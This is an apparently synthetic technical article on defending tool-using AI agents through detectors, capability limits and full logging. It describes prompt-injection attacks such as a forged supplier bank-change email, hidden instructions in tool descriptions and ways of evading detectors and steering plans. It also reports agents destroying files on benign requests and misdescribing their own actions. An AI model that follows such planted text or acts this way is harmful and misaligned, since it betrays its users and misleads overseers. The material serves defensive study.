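# Layered defence for AI agents that use tools: cheap detection, restricted capabilities and complete logging

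## How an agent's tool use goes wrong, and the three layers of defence

Layered defence is a way to secure AI agents, programs in which a language model reads outside material, such as emails and web pages, and then acts through software tools. It combines a detector that takes little compute and screens what the agent reads, limits on what its tools can do, and a complete log of what it read and did. Engineers who use this approach assume that an attacker or an accident can defeat any one layer, so they arrange the others to keep the resulting damage limited and traceable.

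An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on their results. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email or making a payment, with its arguments (for example, the recipient or the amount). The model only writes these requests. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the calls and returns the results.

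### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, facts about the local environment and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

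Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so a sentence that enters at the third step is still there at the thirtieth. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and the model works from that list from then on.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). In the terms of *ChainWatch* (2026), the application the user sees (the host) connects through a client to servers. Each server offers tools, and the model uses their written descriptions to choose among them. In July 2026, the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

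### Why data can act as instructions

Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately from the command so that the database treats it only as data. Language models have no equivalent to parameterised queries. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and that nothing in this process separates instructions from data.

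Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item has a role, and the roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. Some developers also mark outside text as data, or train models to prioritise genuine instructions over anything in that text that looks like one. These measures make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they cannot rule it out, because a label only shifts the model's prediction, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from treating input as a command.

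Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads as data, and the agent follows them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and on applications they had built. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or account, only a web page that the agent may retrieve or an email to its owner. Greshake and colleagues singled out email assistants, which can receive a malicious prompt and also send it on to others.

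The confusion matters more because text from strangers can trigger harmful actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the parties whose instructions an agent should follow: the developer first, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and the environment last. But most implementations feed tool results back to the model as if they were authoritative. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers to it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, likewise found that actions triggered by user requests, files and tool output all run with the user's full authority.

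### A supplier changes its bank details

Suppose an AI office assistant has separate tools for reading a company's supplier emails, looking up invoices and paying them from the company's bank account. The payment tool takes an invoice number, an amount and a destination account. An employee asks the assistant to pay whatever is due. One new email, sent in the name of a regular supplier, says the supplier has changed banks and asks for its open invoice to be paid to a new account. The assistant reads the email, looks up the invoice, finds that the amount matches and proposes a payment to the new account. The employee expected calls of each of these kinds.

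If a fraudster wrote the message, this is indirect prompt injection. The email doesn't need an explicit order to ignore previous instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine note about a restructuring. It lists some plausible chores, along with a statement that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to process employee profiles and a request to send an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on that day's emails.

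The company can lose the same money without any fraudster. The supplier's clerk may mistype a digit of the new account number, or the invoice records may list two firms under nearly the same name. A hazard is a feature of the environment that turns an ordinary action into harm, whether or not there is an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, makes the same distinction between attacks on agents and harm that an agent does while trying to fulfil a benign request.

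*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and collected variations of harmless requests that led them to cause damage. In one group of cases, the agents treated source files and backups as clutter and deleted them. In another, 9.4% of the total, loosely worded requests to copy or synchronise files led agents to perform destructive resets or to move files that the user wanted copied.

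*SEAM* (2026) tested tasks whose danger was visible only on the screen, and paired them with harmless twins. Agents built on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) carried out the harm in 70.9 to 91.6% of cases without a reasoning step and in 17.5 to 51.9% with one, and they completed more than nine in ten of the harmless twins. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction reduced the rate of harm for general-purpose models to between 1.1 and 22.0%. So the models could mostly recognise the danger, but did not act on it when only the screen showed it. Proprietary models rarely did the harm, but they also left much of the harmless work undone. The agents that did the harm gave too little weight to text from the environment, whereas an injection succeeds because the model gives such text too much. Training a model to disregard what it reads may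 therefore make injections less successful but cause the model to miss more dangers shown only on the screen.

The boundary between attack and hazard is not always sharp. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests agents only on benign instructions, counts among its dangers a task whose target address leads to a phishing site. Someone built that site to deceive, but the page need not contain any instructions to an agent. Incident records are needed to determine which of the two sources does more damage in practice, but the difference matters for the design of a defence either way. A detector that looks for planted instructions won't catch a mistyped digit, while a limit on payments works the same way whatever caused the mistake.

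### What each layer does

A cheap detector is a check that is fast and inexpensive enough to run on every input but makes more errors. In the example, it scans the supplier's email before the text reaches the model. It may flag the email for requesting a change of bank details, or it may let it through, because companies do change banks and the wording of one email seldom shows whether this supplier has. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

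A capability constraint limits which tools, arguments, data or destinations an agent can use, and is enforced outside the model. Suppose the payment tool accepts only accounts on a list that the finance department maintains. Even if the email misleads the model, the payment fails because ordinary code checks the account number against the list and finds no match. *AgentShield* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which raised no false alarms in 485 trials with one small model, GPT-4o-mini. That result depends on having a complete list of approved values for each environment. The check also doesn't control how values get onto the list, so if someone in finance believes the same email and adds the new account, the fraudulent payment will go through.

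Logging helps only after the payment has been made, when the real supplier asks why its invoice hasn't been paid. An investigator can then look up the email as the model received it, the result of the invoice search and the payment call with its account number, and establish that the number came from the email and not from the company's records. The provenance of a piece of information is its recorded origin and the path by which it reached an action.

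An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log, since the agent can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools it called. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) records the messages between agent and tools for this reason. *ChainWatch* points out that the MCP specification does not require audit logging of tool calls, so a company cannot rely on the protocol to provide a log. The harness is the natural place for one, because every action passes through it. Who can write to the log also matters. *Ring-0 by Default* observes that agents commonly keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify.

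### What counts as a frame

Each log entry is a frame, which contains everything the model received and sent at one step, in its exact form. Full frame logging means storing every frame whole rather than just a summary, such as the tool's name and the time.

*SnapGuard* (2026), a study of web agents that work from screenshots, has a notation that helps to show what this includes. At step *t* the agent chooses its action by the rule

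aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

where *p* is the prompt (the system's instructions and the user's request), *hₜ* the history of earlier screenshots and actions, *xₜ* the current screenshot, and π the model. The frame for step *t* therefore has to contain all of *p*, *hₜ*, *xₜ* and *aₜ*. For the office assistant, which works with text, the latest tool result takes the place of the screenshot. The list of tools and their descriptions belongs in the frame as well, since the model chooses from it.

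Some records look complete but don't meet the definition's requirement of "exact form". A harness may shrink a large screenshot before the model receives it, so small print that an investigator can read in the original may have been illegible to the model. Likewise, if the harness has condensed a long conversation, the model may have had only a summary of the supplier's email at the payment step. If the log contains the original email but not the summary, an investigator would be misled about what the payment was based on.

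Some engineers call a single screenshot a frame, as in film, and others use the word for one protocol message. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), for example, uses it for the short messages, in a format called JSON-RPC, that pass between an MCP host and a tool server. Neither is a frame in the sense defined above. A screenshot leaves out the instructions and the model's reply, and a protocol message shows what the harness exchanged with a tool, which can differ from what the harness then gave the model.

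### Why each layer presumes that the others fail

The design is based on the claim that no layer is reliable alone, so engineers should build each one on the assumption that the others may fail. The payment constraint has to hold when the detector has passed a forged email, and the log has to be complete when both have let the payment through. Security engineers can describe such layers as individually defeatable, meaning that beating one must not by itself defeat the rest. Each layer should still be strong, but the layers must also be independent, which is easy to overlook. If one model both screens the email and approves the payment, a single persuasive message may beat both checks.

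Few people who work on the problem now expect detection to be enough. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text in the prompt can override. David C similarly recommends making attacks harder, constraining the system's actions with safeguards that do not use a language model, and logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output.

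Chu argues more formally that a defence that examines only one part of an agent system is no better than no defence at catching an attack whose content is only in another part. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which the supplier fraud does not fully meet. The forged account number enters through the email but appears again as an argument of the payment call, so a constraint that never examines the email can still stop the fraud. Chu's argument is a good reason to place defences at several points, but testing is needed to find out how much a given combination helps.

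Both ideas behind the design are older than language models. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs, goes back to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *SafeHarness* (2026) cites them and applies the rule to tool calls. It sorts tools into five tiers of risk, from read-only to destructive, and blocks any call above the tier currently allowed. Under this rule, the office assistant couldn't make payments while it was sorting the mail.

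Security engineers borrowed the military term "defence in depth" for using several different safeguards against an attacker, so that one failure does not open the whole system. For AI agents, the term now covers investigation as well as prevention. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a defence-in-depth model for markets of interacting agents. The model includes tools for analysis after an incident and standard logs of prompts, tool calls, outputs and the state of the environment.

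## Cheap detection: screening what the agent reads

### Where a detector sits and what it returns

The harness sends a copy of each tool result to the detector and gives the result to the model only if the detector passes it. In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a screen for coding agents and general assistants. Each of its pattern rules returns a label (benign, suspicious or malicious) with a confidence between 0 and 1. The screen blocks a text when a rule labels it malicious with confidence at or above that rule's threshold. Other designs add an intermediate outcome, in which a slower check examines the text.

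Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of malicious texts it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both.

The harness must also define what happens when the detector crashes or times out. CAITLYN lets the text through in that case, so that a broken rule cannot stop ordinary work. However, this means an attacker who can make the detector time out can get past it.

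Tool descriptions need screening too. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an MCP client places each tool's description in the model's context, where the model treats it as trusted guidance. In one case the paper cites, a tool that offered a fact of the day carried hidden instructions to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. A provider can also publish a harmless tool, wait until people depend on it and then change it. Wang and colleagues found that MCP implementations did not require signed versions or checks on updates. The harness therefore has to scan each description at installation and again whenever it changes.

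### Kinds of detector and what they cost

The detectors that use the least computing power search for fixed patterns, such as the words "ignore previous" or the path of a password file. In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) screened tool descriptions this way in an average of 1.8 milliseconds and caught 38.9% of the attacks. Their first set of patterns missed fewer attacks but rejected many harmless descriptions. They narrowed the patterns because a match at this stage leads straight to rejection. They report a precision (the share of alerts that are real) of 97.7%, but no false-alarm rate. About 41% of their test items were attacks, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

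A pattern matcher's detection rate depends mostly on how the attack is worded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the patterns in its author's open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three public test sets. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only about 37% of instructions that read like part of a normal task. False alarm rates also varied widely. The patterns flagged 3 of 339 harmless texts (0.9%) containing words typical of attacks, but 31.8% of the harmless requests in another test set, AgentHarm, where ordinary administrative wording triggered them.

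A small trained classifier is a compact language model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is an attack. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for instance, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. The classifier in MCP-Guard took 55 milliseconds per description and caught 93.5% of attacks, and its false-alarm rate works out at about 2.3%. Training on MCP attacks had raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 96.0%. However, the training and test examples came from the same collection, so these figures probably overstate its performance.

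A probe avoids a separate pass over the text. While the agent's model processes an email, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe turns these numbers into a score:

s = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Computing this score adds almost nothing to the model's existing work. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The tests in *CAITLYN*, *MCP-Guard* and *SnapGuard* do not include a probe on the agent's own model, so there are no figures for comparing one with other detectors. The most similar detector is a simple classifier that *SnapGuard* trained on the output of a separate image model. It took 0.04 seconds per image, caught 44% of attacks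 and flagged 25% of harmless images.

Asking a second language model whether the text contains an attack takes more computation than the other options. In tests by Xing and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini took 0.79 seconds and caught 97.0% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 5.8%. Results varied greatly between models. TinyLlama, a very small model, caught only 13.7% of attacks. Gemma 7B caught 90.7%, but it also flagged about 95% of the harmless descriptions, which makes it useless as a screen. An attacker can also try to inject instructions into the second model, because it reads the attacker's text.

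Liang and colleagues ran several of these detectors on the same four test sets. In AgentDojo, the planted instructions are in data that tools return, which is close to the office assistant's situation. In ASPI they are in the user's answer to a question from the agent, and in SafeClawBench they are in the user's own request. The table gives detection rates for each set and the false-alarm rate on a shared pool of harmless texts.

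| Detector | Time per text | AgentDojo | ASPI | SafeClawBench | AgentDefense | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 text patterns | under 1 ms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Small trained classifier | 50–70 ms | 96.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 3.7–5.0 s | 100.0% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| CAITLYN (patterns, then a language model) | 2.1–2.5 s | 100.0% | 76.3% | 63.7% | 76.4% | 2.8% |

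CAITLYN takes more than two thousand times as long as the pattern matcher to inspect a text. Two parallel calls to a language model take up almost all of that time. An agent that makes a hundred tool calls would spend about four minutes waiting for inspections. When the model service was busy, the average inspection time rose to 5.2 seconds. Money is a smaller concern, since each inspection costs roughly a thirtieth of a cent, or between $300 and $400 for a million tool results. Whole runs with CAITLYN often finished sooner than undefended ones, but partly because blocking a text ended the task early.

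The classifier did nearly as well as CAITLYN on planted instructions in tool results, in a small fraction of the time. But when Liang and colleagues ran it with five agents, it wrongly blocked 57.7% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks in OpenCode and none in the other four. Only OpenCode received the test texts through a working MCP connection, so tests on isolated texts may understate how often a classifier interrupts real work.

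### Screenshots

Some agents operate a browser from screenshots alone, so a text detector has no text to search. An attacker who controls a website can place instructions in a pop-up, a chat message or an email displayed on the page. VPI-Bench, a public test set, contains such attacks on agents that use a browser or a whole computer. *SnapGuard* used these attacks and six other kinds to test whether a detector can work without a large vision model.

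The detector makes two checks. One measures how much the sharpness of detail varies across the image. At each pixel it computes the gradient, which is large where brightness changes abruptly, and then takes the variance of the gradient's size over the whole screenshot:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Ordinary pages mix photographs, text and empty space, so they score high. Pages with injected content tended to be smoother. Two harmless examples scored around 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The detector treats anything below 4,450 as suspicious. The other check extracts text from the original screenshot and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, then searches both for phrases that call for action, such as a request for a password.

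SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks on average, with 9% false alarms. It took 1.81 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, nearly all of it spent extracting text. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, took 14.5 seconds and caught 55% with no false alarms. GPT-4o did better on the VPI-Bench attacks, catching 89% and 93% against SnapGuard's 82% and 81%. SnapGuard's higher average comes mainly from attacks that GPT-4o missed almost entirely, including changes to pixels that a person would not notice. The best of the detectors built for text caught 29% when given text extracted from the images.

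SnapGuard's false-alarm rate was 14% on full screenshots, as opposed to single images with text in them. If false alarms were independent, an agent that took twenty screenshots would have a 95% chance of at least one. Successive screenshots often show much the same page, so the real figure is probably lower, but blocking on every alarm would still stop many long tasks. Part of the difficulty is that SnapGuard receives only the image, not the user's request, so it can't distinguish a "pay now" button that the user wants from one that an attacker has added.

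### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast check first and a slower one only if the first result calls for it. The time saved depends on which texts the fast check can settle by itself. In MCP-Guard, the fast check is a set of patterns that can reject a description but not clear it, so everything it doesn't reject goes on to the classifier. The two together took an average of 49 milliseconds, compared with 55 for the classifier alone. Even this small saving depended on two in five items in the test set being attacks. In ordinary traffic nearly every text is harmless, so nearly every text would go through both checks. CAITLYN has the same arrangement. A cascade can save time on harmless texts only if the fast check is allowed to clear them, and then no later stage can catch the attacks it misses.

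Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that risk in *Spider-Sense*. As a lightweight first check, they add instructions telling the agent's own model to mark any request, plan, action or tool result that seems suspicious. Only marked items are inspected. The inspection converts the item into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to stored attacks. If there is a close match, the inspection ends there. Otherwise, a language model examines the item alongside the most similar cases.

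With the model Qwen-max, this reduced the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) from 45.5% to 13.6% and made runs 8% longer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 35.2% to 9.5%, but runs took 37% longer. The false alarm rates were 10.4% and 19.1% respectively, on harmless cases that Yu and colleagues had written to resemble attacks. Two rival defences that relied on regular checks made runs three to five times as long. This defence takes less time, but it relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, so the inspection never starts if the supplier's email seems unremarkable to that model.

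The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the order of the stages. If both stages must agree to raise an alert, false alarms fall but the system misses some attacks. If either stage can raise an alert, detection and false alarms both rise. MCP-Guard's results follow the second pattern. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a final judge raised detection from 94.0% to 99.5%, while the false-alarm rate implied by the published precision rose from about 2.7% to 6.4%.

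### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000,000 tool results a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless results. It flags 90 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless results. Only 0.9% of the day's 10,089 alerts are real. In general,

P(malicious | alert) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

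where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all results that are malicious. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms does far more for the quality of alerts than catching more attacks. A perfect detection rate would add ten real alerts a day, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

The formula also shows why a test set's precision doesn't hold in daily use. MCP-Guard's patterns had a precision of 97.7% when two items in five were attacks. If one item in 10,000 were an attack, the same patterns would produce about 39 real alerts and 6,400 false ones, a precision of 0.6%.

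A second stage helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first stage's. If it examines only the 10,089 flagged results, catches 95% of the attacks among them and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest, about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alerts are then real, but the two stages together miss about 14 attacks a day instead of 10.

Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because a security newsletter that quotes an attack could easily set off both a pattern matcher and a judge. If the second stage also flagged 20% of the harmless results that the first had flagged, about 2,000 false alerts would remain and only 4% of alerts would be real.

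Published tests are also too small to establish the low false-alarm rates that this volume requires. A detector that raised no alarms on 339 harmless texts, the number Munirathinam used, could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless texts with no alarms, and those texts would have to resemble the company's own traffic.

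A detector with a 1% false alarm rate should not block text automatically, because a task with a hundred tool results would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, again assuming independent errors. Automatic blocking makes sense only for patterns that almost never occur in harmless text. For other alerts, the harness can send the text to a slower check, ask an employee to confirm any payment that follows a flagged email, or mark the log entry for review. At five minutes per alert, two analysts could review the 186 alerts left by the second stage in a day, but they could not keep up with 10,000.

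The absence of an alert also doesn't show that a text is safe. If a detector catches 90% of malicious emails and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in seven attempts. The harness therefore shouldn't give the agent more freedom when the detector finds nothing.

### What gets past a detector

Liang and colleagues built a test set of 200 attacks that, like the forged supplier email, read as normal business. The attacks planted altered vendor contacts and download addresses in files, search results and web pages. On three agents, they succeeded between 72.5% and 80.0% of the time against every fixed defence tested, including CAITLYN in its original form. In one case, a file listed a company's genuine security contact and then gave the attacker's address in a later status field. Each line was plausible on its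 own, and only the contradiction between them revealed the attack. The forged supplier email may not contain even that clue, because the old account number is in the company's records.

A detector can also learn the style of its examples instead of what makes them harmful. Munirathinam tested one that looks for changes in writing style within a document. It had scored perfectly on examples generated for that purpose, but it missed all 30 attacks in a new set of business documents, where the planted text matched the tone of its surroundings. The tool's pattern matcher and two newer detectors together caught 22 of the 30.

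Other attacks succeed because the detector and the model do not process the same content. *SnapGuard* gives the example of a government form on which ordinary text extraction found only the usual labels, while an inverted copy of the form revealed faint instructions telling the agent to abandon its task. CAITLYN inspects only the beginning and end of an input longer than one mebibyte (about a million characters of plain English), so it does not examine an instruction in the middle. An image can also show different content after the harness resizes it. The detector should therefore receive the full input, exactly as the model will receive it.

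Attackers also adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who could adjust to each one, and the attackers got past most of them in the great majority of attempts. Later tests of single detectors gave similar results. Munirathinam rewrote twenty attacks with synonyms that one detector did not recognise, and the number it caught fell from 19 to none. The writing-style detector ignores texts of fewer than a hundred tokens, so it caught none of the attacks that were kept short. The full set of detectors still caught all twenty of the short attacks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the attacks were tailored to one detector rather than the whole set, and Munirathinam was also the tool's author.

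When an attack gets through, CAITLYN uses a language model to propose a new rule. A separate program accepts the rule only if it matches all the supplied attack samples and at most one of five harmless samples. The new rules roughly halved the success rate of the 200 business-style attacks, to about 39%. Producing four usable rules took 77 attempts, and all four were narrow.

Liang and colleagues then gave an attacker the rules and five tries at disguising each attack, and reported after each try whether the text had passed. The attacker got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks through. Another 50 could not be disguised because they depended on a fixed string that the rules matched. After a further round of learning, the rules caught all 38, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For the company with a million tool results a day, that would mean about 20,000 false alerts instead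 of 4,000.

Even a perfect detector of malicious text would miss ordinary hazards, such as the clerk's mistyped digit, because they contain no malicious text. *CAITLYN*, *MCP-Guard* and *SnapGuard* measure detection only on attacks, so their results don't cover accidents.

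## Capability constraints: limiting what a misled agent can do

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

A developer could add a rule to the office assistant's prompt telling it never to pay an account missing from the company's records. The model would probably follow the rule most of the time. But the rule would only be text in the prompt, and conflicting text in a supplier's email could lead the model to ignore it. The rule can also drop out of the prompt during a long task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which programs that condense long conversations kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. It also cites a study of the rule files that harnesses load into the prompt, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

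A capability constraint avoids this problem because ordinary code applies it after the model has written its request, so the wording of the email cannot affect it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* argues that the application around the model is the only layer that its builders fully control. Two organisations with the same model and tools can have very different security, depending on how they restrict the agent in that layer.

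A second model that screens an agent's commands is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison discussed a failure of Claude's Auto Mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands. The classifier allowed a command that created a malware process. When the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the process, the classifier blocked that command. Willison recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine), restricting their network access and keeping credentials out of their reach.

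### One payment, six limits

Suppose the assistant has read the forged email and proposes to pay an open invoice of £8,400 to the new account.

The simplest constraint is an allowlist, a list of the tools the agent may use. The employee asked for payments, so the payment tool is on the list and the call goes through. If the employee had asked only for a summary of the day's emails, the same call would have failed. An allowlist limits what an attacker can make the agent do, but it can't separate good from bad uses of a tool the task requires.

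An argument check examines the values in a tool call. If the account has to match the finance department's list, a payment to any other account fails, including one with a mistyped digit. Developers usually have to add such checks themselves. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, which found that all three restricted the agent's tools but none checked argument values by default. The check also needs a trusted value to compare against, which doesn't exist yet for a new supplier.

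Credentials determine what the payment service will accept from the assistant. If the assistant uses the finance director's login, it can do everything the director can. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, starting it with no permissions and letting each permission it receives expire when the task ends. Some harnesses issue short-lived "leases" based on the user's request, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions it already has. A lease for paying this supplier's invoices would not stop the forged payment unless it also specified the account, but it would stop the assistant from paying other suppliers or making another payment the next day.

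A limit on network destinations doesn't help here either, because the payment goes to the company's own bank, but it would stop a misled assistant from sending the supplier list to an attacker's server. The limit also has to cover tools that only read web pages, since an agent can leak data by including it in the address it requests.

A spending cap of £10,000 a day would allow the £8,400 payment but block a second one of that size on the same day. The cap has to apply to the running total, because an attacker could split a large sum into small payments. The harness should also store that total where the agent can't change it.

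Finally, the harness can hold the payment until an employee confirms it. Microsoft advises developers to define in code when confirmation is required, because a model misled by an email may also conclude that nobody needs to review the payment. The confirmation message should include the one suspicious fact, which is that the account differs from the one on record. The harness must also count how often it uses each approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that retry a step or resume after a crash and so carry out one approved action several times, each time with a new single-use token. To prevent this, the system that issues approvals should keep a permanent count outside the prompt.

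Only the argument check and a well-designed confirmation would stop this particular payment. The other four limit how much more the attacker could do.

### The confused deputy

The allowlist fails here because of a problem that programmers knew about long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

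The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to state which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

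The office assistant is in the same position. It has the company's authority to pay suppliers, but the account number comes from a stranger's email. The assistant's permission to use the payment tool doesn't show that anyone entitled to choose the account chose this one.

Hardy's solution was to replace names with capabilities. In this older, narrower sense, a capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user could then no longer direct the compiler to the billing file just by knowing its name. A payment tool could likewise accept a reference to a supplier's record instead of an account number. The assistant could choose which supplier to pay, but the account would always come from the record.

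This works when developers know in advance where each value should come from, but it is harder to apply inside the model. The compiler's programmers could find the line that wrote the debugging output and attach the user's authority to it, but a language model processes its instructions and the email as one text. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies, and the news site The Record, reporting on his article, notes that the traditional fixes don't apply to them. Developers can still separate the instructions from the email by using more than one model.

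### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in CaMeL (2025). Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, describe it as a combination of three techniques. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the emails, and writes a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model reads untrusted text when the program requires it, but has no tools and can only return a value. For the supplier payment, the program might look like this:

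```
invoice = find_open_invoice("Supplier Ltd")
email   = read_latest_email("Supplier Ltd")
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", email)
send_payment(invoice, account)
```

The email can't add a fifth line, because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the email. But it can still determine the value of `account`, so the forged account number would reach the last line. To prevent this, CaMeL's third technique has the interpreter label each value with its origin and pass the label on to any value computed from it. A policy can then require that a destination account come from the company's records, and the interpreter refuses this payment because the account number came from the email.

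Without such a policy, a fixed plan offers little protection against this kind of fraud. Ji and colleagues give an example from IsolateGPT, another system that plans before it acts. A user asked the agent to refund $10 to a friend, and the plan was to read recent transactions and then send money. The transaction data contained an injected instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The payment went through because sending money was the next step in the plan.

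Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL without the parts that require manual configuration. Across three public test sets, the attack success rate was 4.8%, compared with 23.7% for the undefended agent. Nearly all the attacks that still succeeded were in one set whose malicious tools closely resembled legitimate ones.

### Using CaMeL to operate a computer

An agent that works from screenshots normally looks at the screen before every click, so its actions are hard to plan in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write a program with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. At each step, a vision model describes the screen, another model call checks the description against a predicted condition and returns true or false, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged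 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run. Programs for the simpler AgentDojo tests averaged 52 lines and 5 calls.

They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) when given a single attempt. A user who wants an invoice paid can't run five plans and keep the best result, so 28% is the more realistic figure until there is a reliable way to choose among plans beforehand. The comparison may also be too favourable to the defence, because the undefended agent was limited to 15 steps and completed only 37.7% of all tasks, compared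 with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 24.4% without the defence. With the defence, it scored 22.0% when allowed one attempt per task and 29.0% when allowed three. The choice of planning model mattered more than the choice of model operating the screen. Three very different screen models scored within about three points of each other on the same 60 tasks.

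The design prevents an attacker from adding steps, but not from influencing which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they made an advertisement look like a cookie notice. Most plans include a routine for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's site. In another, they altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned the wrong location for the target item.

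One additional check compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. This worked when the code labelled the item as an advertisement but failed when the attacker could replace the label. Another check used a second vision model to confirm the answer, but that model missed the altered pixels even at a setting that produced many false alarms. The tests assumed that the attacker knew the task and could roughly predict the agent's plan. Steering a bank transfer would be harder than faking a cookie notice, because the attacker would have to mislead the vision model several times in ways that fit the plan.

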